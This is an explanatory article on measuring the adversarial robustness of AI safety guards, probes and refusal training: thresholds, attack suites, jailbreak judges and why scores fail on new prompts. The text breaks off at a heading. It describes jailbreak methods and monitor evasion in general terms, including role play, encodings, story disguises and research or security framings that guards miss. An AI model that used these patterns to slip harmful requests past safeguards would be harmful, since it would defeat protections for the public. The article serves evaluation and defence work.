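# Adversarial robustness of AI safety models, and why it may not survive updates

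## What are AI safety models, and what would it mean for one to be robust?

An AI safety model is a machine-learning model used at least partly to stop harmful requests, outputs or actions. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run these models inside or beside the main language model, for example to block requests for help with a nerve agent. Some people reword a blocked request and try again, and a few spend weeks looking for a wording that works. A safety model is adversarially robust if it behaves correctly even on the worst input an attacker may choose, whereas ordinary accuracy is an average over inputs that were not chosen to cause mistakes. Companies change their safety models often, and a new version may lack robustness that testers found in the old one.

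### Guards, probes and refusals

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-copied example. It is a small language model, Llama 2 7B, trained on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses that the team collected. Its input is a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and if the word is "unsafe", the categories that apply come next. The probability of that first word serves as a score. Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the guard.

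Later guards vary this design. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) answers yes or no for a named risk and attaches a probability. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate judgement on whether the assistant refused. In the paper's example, a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Answering and refusing are both harmless, so a harm label alone cannot show that a refusal was needless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others would not. One variant scores an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the main model is still producing it.

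Activation classifiers, often called probes, work on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers, called activations, and developers train a small classifier on them. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over the text. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of much larger language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A guard that works on text can move from one chatbot to another fairly easily, but a probe depends on how one saved version of a model arranges its activations, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.

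The main language model is itself a safety model if its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training requires no extra computation when the model is used, but alone it is a weak barrier against a determined attacker. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a safeguarded model give help it should withhold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the model's own refusals stopped 14% of them, and that adding guard models on input and output raised this to more than 95%.

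Operators therefore combine these layers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had all of them, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how they work together. Suppose a user asks for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Because this one does, the system escalates it to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the content under a written taxonomy of threats and can block the reply. Meanwhile, the main model may itself refuse. If it starts to answer, activation classifiers run alongside it. If these detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text until a separate check either clears it or confirms the harm, which ends the reply. Repeated attempts can lead to an account review and a ban. A biologist in OpenAI's programme for vetted researchers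 may get help with the same request, because a more permissive configuration applies to that account.

The slow reasoning model comes second because it uses a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists the same limitation for a similar guard that is openly available. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a guard that reasons directly from a policy.

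### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Most guards and probes give each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and flag the input when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that someone has to choose. The system misses harmful inputs that score at or below $\tau$, and harmless inputs that score above it are false positives. Lowering $\tau$ catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one.

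Kramár and colleagues wrote their choice down as a formula. They picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates,

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack. These weights are a judgement about whom to inconvenience, and a bank or a school might choose others. Nor does a sensible formula guarantee a sensible result on unfamiliar inputs. The team set its thresholds on short prompts and then tested on very long ones. One probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts but missed 88% of the long prompts that contained an attack. Another probe caught every one of those attacks and flagged 44% of the ordinary prompts.

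At scale, even small differences in a guard system's refusal rate affect many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic and its successor refused 0.05%, which is 3,800 and 500 refusals per million requests.

A guard that blocks everything is perfectly robust on harmful inputs, because no wording can get past it, but it is useless. An early Anthropic prototype came close to this. It withstood two months of organised attack but refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to be practical. A robustness figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, before attackers began testing.

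Whether a safety model's answer is correct depends on whose policy supplies the labels. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The Qwen Team reported F1 scores for both modes. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that were flagged. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, the same model with the same weights scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

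### From average error to worst case

Researchers began to judge classifiers by the inputs they handle worst mainly because of work on images and malware. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could systematically alter malicious PDF files to evade learned detectors. Later that year Christian Szegedy and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel an image, and that the altered images often fooled other networks too. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

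*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, offered an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by $\varepsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, this increase can be large even though no single pixel has visibly changed. The paper argued that neural networks are linear enough to be vulnerable to the same attack. Its authors also trained a network on attacked images so that it learned to handle them, a method now called adversarial training.

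The standard definition of the attack on an image classifier follows from this work. In the notation of Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} L(y, f(x')), \qquad \mathcal{B}(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label and $f$ the classifier. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. The set $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Under one common choice of distance, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The model is robust at $x$ if it labels every image in $\mathcal{B}(x)$ correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under every attack tried within the limit.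 A failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists. A proof that no attack within the limit can succeed is called a certificate.

The formula works for images because a small enough $\varepsilon$ both limits the attacker and guarantees that the true label stays the same, since a slightly altered panda is still a panda. Text has no agreed quantity that does both. Letters and words are discrete, and the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models and found that adding a single token, about the smallest edit possible, could deceive them 44.5% of the time on average. But a translation or a cipher may replace every character and leave the harmful request intact.

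An attacker also has no reason to stay close to any original text. For a safety model, $\mathcal{B}(x)$ would have to contain every message that serves the same harmful goal, and nobody can write that set down. Testers therefore have to check case by case that an altered message still serves the goal. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise attack prompts as stories, they needed another automated check to confirm that the replies were still harmful, because the rewriting could have made a malicious prompt harmless.

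### Stating the threat model

Without an $\varepsilon$, a claim of robustness needs a fuller description of the attacker. A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and about what the attacker can change.

Robustness goals differ by domain. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 card that serious misuse of a model for hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so its cyber safeguards focus more on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many harmful requests, than on tricks that yield one answer. Testers must also define what counts as a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's reply.

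An attacker may know almost nothing about a safety model or everything about it. An ordinary chatbot user sees only replies and refusals, whereas anyone can download Llama Guard and examine every weight. OpenAI gave its outside testers a level of access between these two, letting them see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, which real attackers would not see. An attacker may be able to change only the message, or also the web pages and files that an AI agent reads.

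The budget covers attempts, working hours, computing power and the number of accounts an attacker can lose. It should also cover damage to the answer, because disguising a request to get it past a safety model can also make the main model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another. The last question is whether the defender may react. During a week-long public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged, although in ordinary service it could have changed them as soon as someone broke through.

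### Why safety models change

In practice, operators update these systems in response to attacks and for several other reasons. An update is any change to the model or the system around it after testing, such as retraining, replacement, compression, a new threshold or an extra layer.

Anthropic built the successor to its first classifiers for most of these reasons. Further testing had found two classes of attack that exploited the separation between the input guard and the output guard, since neither evaluated the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input guard with a classifier that reads both sides. That raised compute use by about half, so they put a first stage that needs less compute in front of the classifier, and later used a probe for that stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute for operators fell from 23.7%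 to about 1%, alongside the drop in refusals. The team had also moved to a newer base model and set new thresholds. An update of this size changes several things at once, which makes it hard to trace a later weakness to its cause.

A new main model forces changes too. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Some changes to the main model have nothing to do with safety. Duan lists quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less computing power to run, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Either change may shift the activations a probe depends on, even though the probe itself stays the same.

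Other updates loosen a safeguard on purpose. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would at first cause legitimate users more friction than it ultimately intended, and that it would keep adjusting them. Such changes come quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates in October 2026 that involve the same model, GPT-6 Luna.

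A published score therefore applies only to one version of a safety model, in one configuration, against one set of attacks. *PGuard* (2026) compares a new guard with a dozen others, but runs Qwen3Guard only in strict mode and uses its own thresholds for two systems that came without official settings. Test conditions matter more with commercial models. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the main model without the classifiers that protect it in deployment, and the fixed prompts among them came from attacker models aimed at earlier GPT models.

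## How is robustness measured with a suite of attacks?

An attack suite is a defined set of attacks that testers run against a model in a fixed way. For language models, they usually summarise the result as an attack success rate, which may mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals reached at least once. These two figures can differ widely on the same data. Both depend on which goals and attacks the testers chose, the number of tries, and the judge that decided which answers were harmful.

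### From a list of goals to a score

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes one such measurement by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of commercial models. The team started with 360 goals, spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half of the goals ask for technical details without stating intent, and half are openly malicious. Outside experts checked the technical half for questions with ordinary uses in teaching or industry, because a harmless answer to one of these would look like a safeguard failure. The team also put every goal to four commercial models ten times without an attack. One model answered 15 of the 360 and the other three answered at most one each, so nearly all later successes had to come from the attacks.

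The robustness score depends partly on which prompts are chosen as attack goals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, began with about 12,000 public prompts and tried them on twelve systems. They kept a prompt only if at least two systems had answered it unsafely, and then preferred those that most systems had handled well. Two reviewers picked the final 264 from the prompts that remained. This selection favors prompts on which an attack can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, but it means the resulting percentage does not estimate how often a typical harmful request would get an unsafe response.

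Timm and colleagues gathered 67 building blocks for attacks, such as role play, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked an experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, to put together another 500. Only two models broke at all. The expert's smaller set contained about six times as many working jailbreaks as the random set on one of them, and about thirteen times as many on the other. Both sets were tested with the same goals, models and judge.

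Running 1,500 combinations on 360 goals and four models would take more than two million attempts, so the team worked in stages. They first tested each combination on eight goals per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new goals, again requiring success on at least half, and then tested those that passed on all 72 goals in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak. If the goals behave like independent draws, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, and one that works 25% of the time has about an 11% chance. The later stages remove most of the weaker jailbreaks that pass the first.

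Testers must then decide how to count repeated tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: the average success rate over all attempts, the share of goals for which any of $N$ attempts succeeds, and the share for which any of several attack variants succeeds. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The average over ten attempts is 5%, but at least one of the ten succeeds for about 40% of goals. Using the same dataset and judge does not remove this problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons leave each attack with its original search settings, so one attack may query the model far more often than another.

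The results also depend on whether testers attack the main model alone or a system that includes filters. Timm and colleagues used the companies' public interfaces, where a filter can reject a request before the main model produces anything. In the runs without attacks, such filters rejected every request to one of the four models, so those runs did not test how that main model would respond on its own.

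### Who decides that an attack worked?

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a language model usually judges them. Timm and colleagues used one to score each answer for compliance, relevance to the goal, and the share of expected harmful content it contained. They counted an answer as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two scales and at least 0.5 on the third.

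Such a judge can raise a false alarm, by calling a harmless answer a successful jailbreak, or it can miss a harmful one. If $p$ is the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, the judge will report

$$\hat{p} = (1-m)\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

The FAR.AI team compared its judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes ($a$) and missed 23.6% of successful ones ($m$). With those errors, a true attack success rate of 50% would appear as 39%, and a true rate of zero would appear as 2.3%. The judge therefore understates attack success against a weak model and slightly overstates it against a very strong one.

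The correction works only if the error rates hold for the answers under test. On a human-labelled set, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. By the formula, a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, even if all of them were harmless. Yet the benchmark's overall figures were 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's answers in general, so the error rates measured on them cannot be used to correct the published totals.

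The accuracy of judges depends a good deal on which answers they grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. One judge had already flagged all of the answers as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. This was a severe test because the easy-to-judge refusals had already been excluded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested one of those four judges on 400 answers that included refusals, and it agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time.

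False alarms also accumulate when an attack makes repeated attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, ten harmless answers to the same goal have a 21% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack that draws up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

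Judges give different results partly because they define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, some require a serious attempt to answer, and others require an answer that would help. Mu compared six well-known judges on the same data, and their F1 scores ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The highest-scoring judge breaks each harmful question into weighted sub-questions. The team that built it also built the 400-answer dataset, which might have favoured it, but it also came first on another team's dataset. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that a success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

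The last step is to report the false positive rate beside the attack success rate, with both measured at the same threshold. Suppose a guard misses 5% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests at one setting, but misses 1% and blocks 8% at a stricter one. Quoting the 1% miss rate with the 1% false positive rate would overstate the guard's performance, because the two figures come from different settings.

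### Fixed suites for image classifiers

Image researchers faced unreliable scores earlier and responded by standardising the attacks. Until about 2020, the people who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, most often with projected gradient descent. This attack changes an image in small steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss, and after every step it moves the image back inside the permitted distance $\varepsilon$. The tester must choose the step size, and a poor choice makes a weak model look robust. The attack can also fail because the model's outputs are so extreme that the computed slope rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published defence. The attack began to work when they divided the model's outputs by a constant, which changes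 none of its decisions.

Their suite, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks that need no tuning. Two follow the slope and adjust their own step size, a third looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between two labels, and a fourth uses no slopes and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For a set of attacks $A$ and $n$ test images,

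$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier still gives the right label. Adding an attack can lower this number but never raise it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

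RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, reflects that caution in its layout. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models by then and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy. The second column can include results from stronger attacks found later. Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model and repeated the older advice to try adaptive attacks too.

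Such a ranking covers one type of image change at a time. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, presents the toolkit *AUTO-ART* and reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness when the tests include several types of change.

### Suites for language models

Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, became templates for testing the robustness of language models. HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and used a classifier trained to judge whether each attack succeeded. JailbreakBench used a fixed set of 100 harmful behaviours, stated its threat models and kept a public archive of successful attack prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks on both benchmarks with the same judge and budget, and found that the two ranked models almost identically. Public archives make results easy to repeat,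 but they also let developers train models on the prompts used to test them, which raises a model's score without making it harder to attack in other ways.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, therefore keeps its attack prompts private. Its design measures each system twice with the same prompts, first as written and then rewritten by known jailbreak techniques, and takes the difference:

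$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe-answer rate}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{safe-answer rate}_{\text{attack}}.$$

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives the results of version 0.5 for 39 text models. Under attack, their safe-answer rates fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade. MLCommons withheld the models' names and warned that its judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

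Version 1.0, published in October 2026, tested eight openly downloadable models with eleven attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The consortium had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge since the earlier test, so the fall from that test's gap of 19.81 points does not show that safety improved. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure.

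An average over attacks also understates how often an attacker who can choose the attack would succeed. Role play and similar templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the overall rate, while encodings and small changes of wording stayed below 15%. AutoAttack would have counted a prompt as broken if any one attack worked, whereas the MLCommons figure averages strong attacks with weak ones. Results also varied widely by harm category. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%, for sexual content.

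Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot yet tell which is right. The models may have recognised the attack or failed to understand the disguised request, or the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer. A developer could also produce this pattern by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading the score alongside a measure of capability.

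### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and human red teams

A static attack is written in advance and not adjusted to the model under test. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static if nothing in it depends on the target's replies, even if a language model rewrote the prompt beforehand. Static suites take few resources to run, and testers can use identical inputs on an old and a new version of a model. But the suites go out of date quickly. The FAR.AI team rebuilt public jailbreaks in a new form because it expected companies to have patched the well-known wordings.

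Some suites contain search procedures instead of fixed inputs. AutoAttack computes new images for each classifier, and several of the HarmBench attacks keep rewriting a request until the target model complies. Using the same procedure on every model keeps the comparison fairly even, and varying the inputs makes the test harder to memorise.

An adaptive attacker studies a specific defence and designs the attack around it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences, although the reported failure rates for most of them had been near zero. Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare models, because if two models face different attacks by different people, a difference in the result may reflect the attackers' skill or patience.

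This problem is greatest with human red teams. People notice odd behaviour that no script tests for and can change their approach halfway through a conversation, but their results depend on who they are, how much they are paid and how long they have. A developer also can't repeat the experiment on the next version, since the same people now know what worked last time and new people have different skills. A sensible programme uses a static suite to compare versions and adaptive attackers to find out how far the score can be trusted.

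### Measuring effort instead of a percentage

A standard success rate counts a jailbreak that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole query budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) therefore scores successes lower if they took more steps. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per goal by the success rate. If attackers use 20 queries per goal on a defended model and succeed on 40% of goals, each success takes an average of 50 queries. If they use 5 queries per goal on the undefended model and succeed on 80%, each success takes 6.25, so the defence has increased the number of queries per success eightfold.

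Queries are a crude unit, because one query may involve a few calculations or a long search. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes about $2NL$ operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 4 trillion for 250 tokens. The team adds up the operations of the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. For each query limit $\lambda$, it then plots the average compute spent so far, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$, against the share of goals reached, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$. One summary of the curve is the compute at which half the goals have fallen,

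$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

On one base model without safety training, three attacks all reached a 100% success rate within ten queries, but the compute they needed to succeed on half the goals ranged from 9.2 trillion to 59.3 trillion operations. Success rates alone would not show this sixfold difference. Measuring compute also shows which attackers a change would deter. From the smallest to the largest of three related models, the compute needed for a demanding gradient-based attack rose twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 trillion operations. The compute needed for a simpler template attack rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion, and that attack still succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model. For another pair of models, which one looked safer depended on how much compute the attacker could use.

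These experiments stopped at ten queries and included no attacks designed against a specific defence, so attacks may need less compute than measured. Compute also leaves out human work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured expert time instead. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared a model that his team broke in about ten minutes with one that took over seven hours, and called this "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute break used a public attack that the team already knew. The time needed therefore depends on what others have published, and a jailbreak that took months to find may require no work from the next person.

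Money can in principle cover several kinds of effort. Timm and colleagues estimate the price of finding one universal jailbreak as roughly

$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried before success}.$$

The assumed attacker screens each candidate on eight goals and confirms the promising ones on 103. The estimated cost for a single domain ranged from about $100 to more than $14,200, a lower limit for cases where no candidate worked. The estimates assume that the attacker already has the team's software and picks candidates at random, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

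### What zero successes can mean

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate per attempt is $p$, the probability of this outcome is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The result is still compatible with a success rate of about 1%. The upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to bring it down to 0.1%.

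Even 0.1% is not a small number for a persistent attacker. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The same model would get through the tester's 300 attempts without failing about 74% of the time. So a tester can easily find no failures in a model that an attacker with a script will probably break. Evaluations that allow ten tries per goal are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist people who can make thousands.

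Both calculations assume independent attempts, and real attempts seldom are. If the tester's 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in 30 near-identical wordings each, and the wordings of one idea always succeed or fail together, the tester has really made ten attempts. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 26%. Timm and colleagues correct for this kind of overlap when they count successful jailbreaks. With a weight $w_v$ for each candidate and an overlap $\rho_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair, the effective number of distinct candidates is

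$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u\, w_v\, \rho_{uv}}.$$

Ten equally weighted jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 between every pair count as only 1.8.

Dependence between attempts can help or hurt the attacker. If the 0.1% is an average over goals, and one goal in a thousand always succeeds while the rest never do, then repeating a request 1,000 times does not help. Bans also cut a series of attempts short. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so 63% may be far too low. Neither bound covers attacks that the tester did not sample, so 300 failed role-play attempts, even if independent, put no limit on the success rate of an encoding trick.

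An attack proves that this version of the system has a weakness if it succeeds and a person confirms that the answer is harmful, but if it fails, another attack might still succeed, as might the same attack under different conditions or with a larger budget. The score from a suite is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness, apart from errors by the judge and chance in the sample, and a better attack can lower it even if the model hasn't changed.

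## Why do good scores on fixed benchmarks not carry over to new attacks?

A guard model can do well on published test prompts and still miss most harmful requests in prompts written after its release. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: harmful requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks that people had posted online in 2022 and 2023, and ordinary chatbot conversations. The other 145 were new, and most presented a request as research, business or customer service. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded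 that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and suggested that some may have been trained on the benchmarks.

### The drop on harmful prompts alone

Those accuracy figures combine two abilities: passing harmless prompts and flagging harmful ones. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. This difference strongly affects a permissive guard such as Llama Guard 3 8B, which passed 97% of harmless prompts but flagged only 22% of harmful ones. Most of its correct answers on the public set came from letting harmless prompts through. The new set had few of those, and the guard's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

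Young's totals are detailed enough to compare the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those 49 can have been harmless. It therefore flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts:

$$\frac{39}{135} \approx 29\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{49}{135} \approx 36\%.$$

The other 718 to 728 prompts it flagged correctly were among the 800 harmful prompts in the public set, a rate of 90 to 91%. The same calculation works for the other guards.

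| Guard | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
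| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is almost as large as before, and the next two guards still lose between 30 and 50 points. Llama Guard 3 8B shows no clear drop because it missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear drop either, but it flagged only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Flagging half of all prompts at random would also score about 50% on both sets and show no gap. The gap would therefore make a poor main measure, since a small one is useful only in a guard that performed well to begin with.

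Some of the errors occurred because the guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses, sometimes producing the content it should have blocked, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did it in 13.6%. An operator who blocks everything without a readable verdict would get different results from these guards than one who lets it through.

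Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one percentage point across seven versions of the instructions, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young interprets Qwen3Guard's consistency as a sign that it understands harm and does not merely match patterns, but this is hard to reconcile with its result on the new prompts.

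### Novelty, difficulty and disputed labels

Besides being newer than the public prompts, the new ones were written to hide their intent. Across all the guards, error rates ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, whose requests are openly harmful. They were about 55% and 57% on the two public collections of jailbreaks, 76.6% on the new requests framed as research, and 96.8% on those framed as corporate security work. Guards evidently had trouble with disguised requests even when the disguise had been online for years, so part of the drop is due to the new prompts' difficulty rather than their novelty.

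Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One new prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Both belong to categories that guards should refuse under the paper's labels. Its annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard's own policy may not forbid such requests. A guard built to detect violence, weapons and abuse, for example, is not designed to enforce a shop's returns policy.

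The sample is small, but its margin of error of about eight points is far too small to explain a drop of more than 50 points. That margin covers only chance in drawing prompts of this kind, not the decision to write this kind of prompt, and the person who wrote them expected them to succeed. The counts are also inconsistent. The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, the comparison of public and new prompts covers nine guards although the text refers to ten, and two tables give different numbers of jailbreaks from each collection. However, the totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts do reproduce the reported accuracies. Qwen3Guard's large drop on harmful prompts is therefore probably real, though its exact size and cause are uncertain.

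### Did the guards see the test beforehand?

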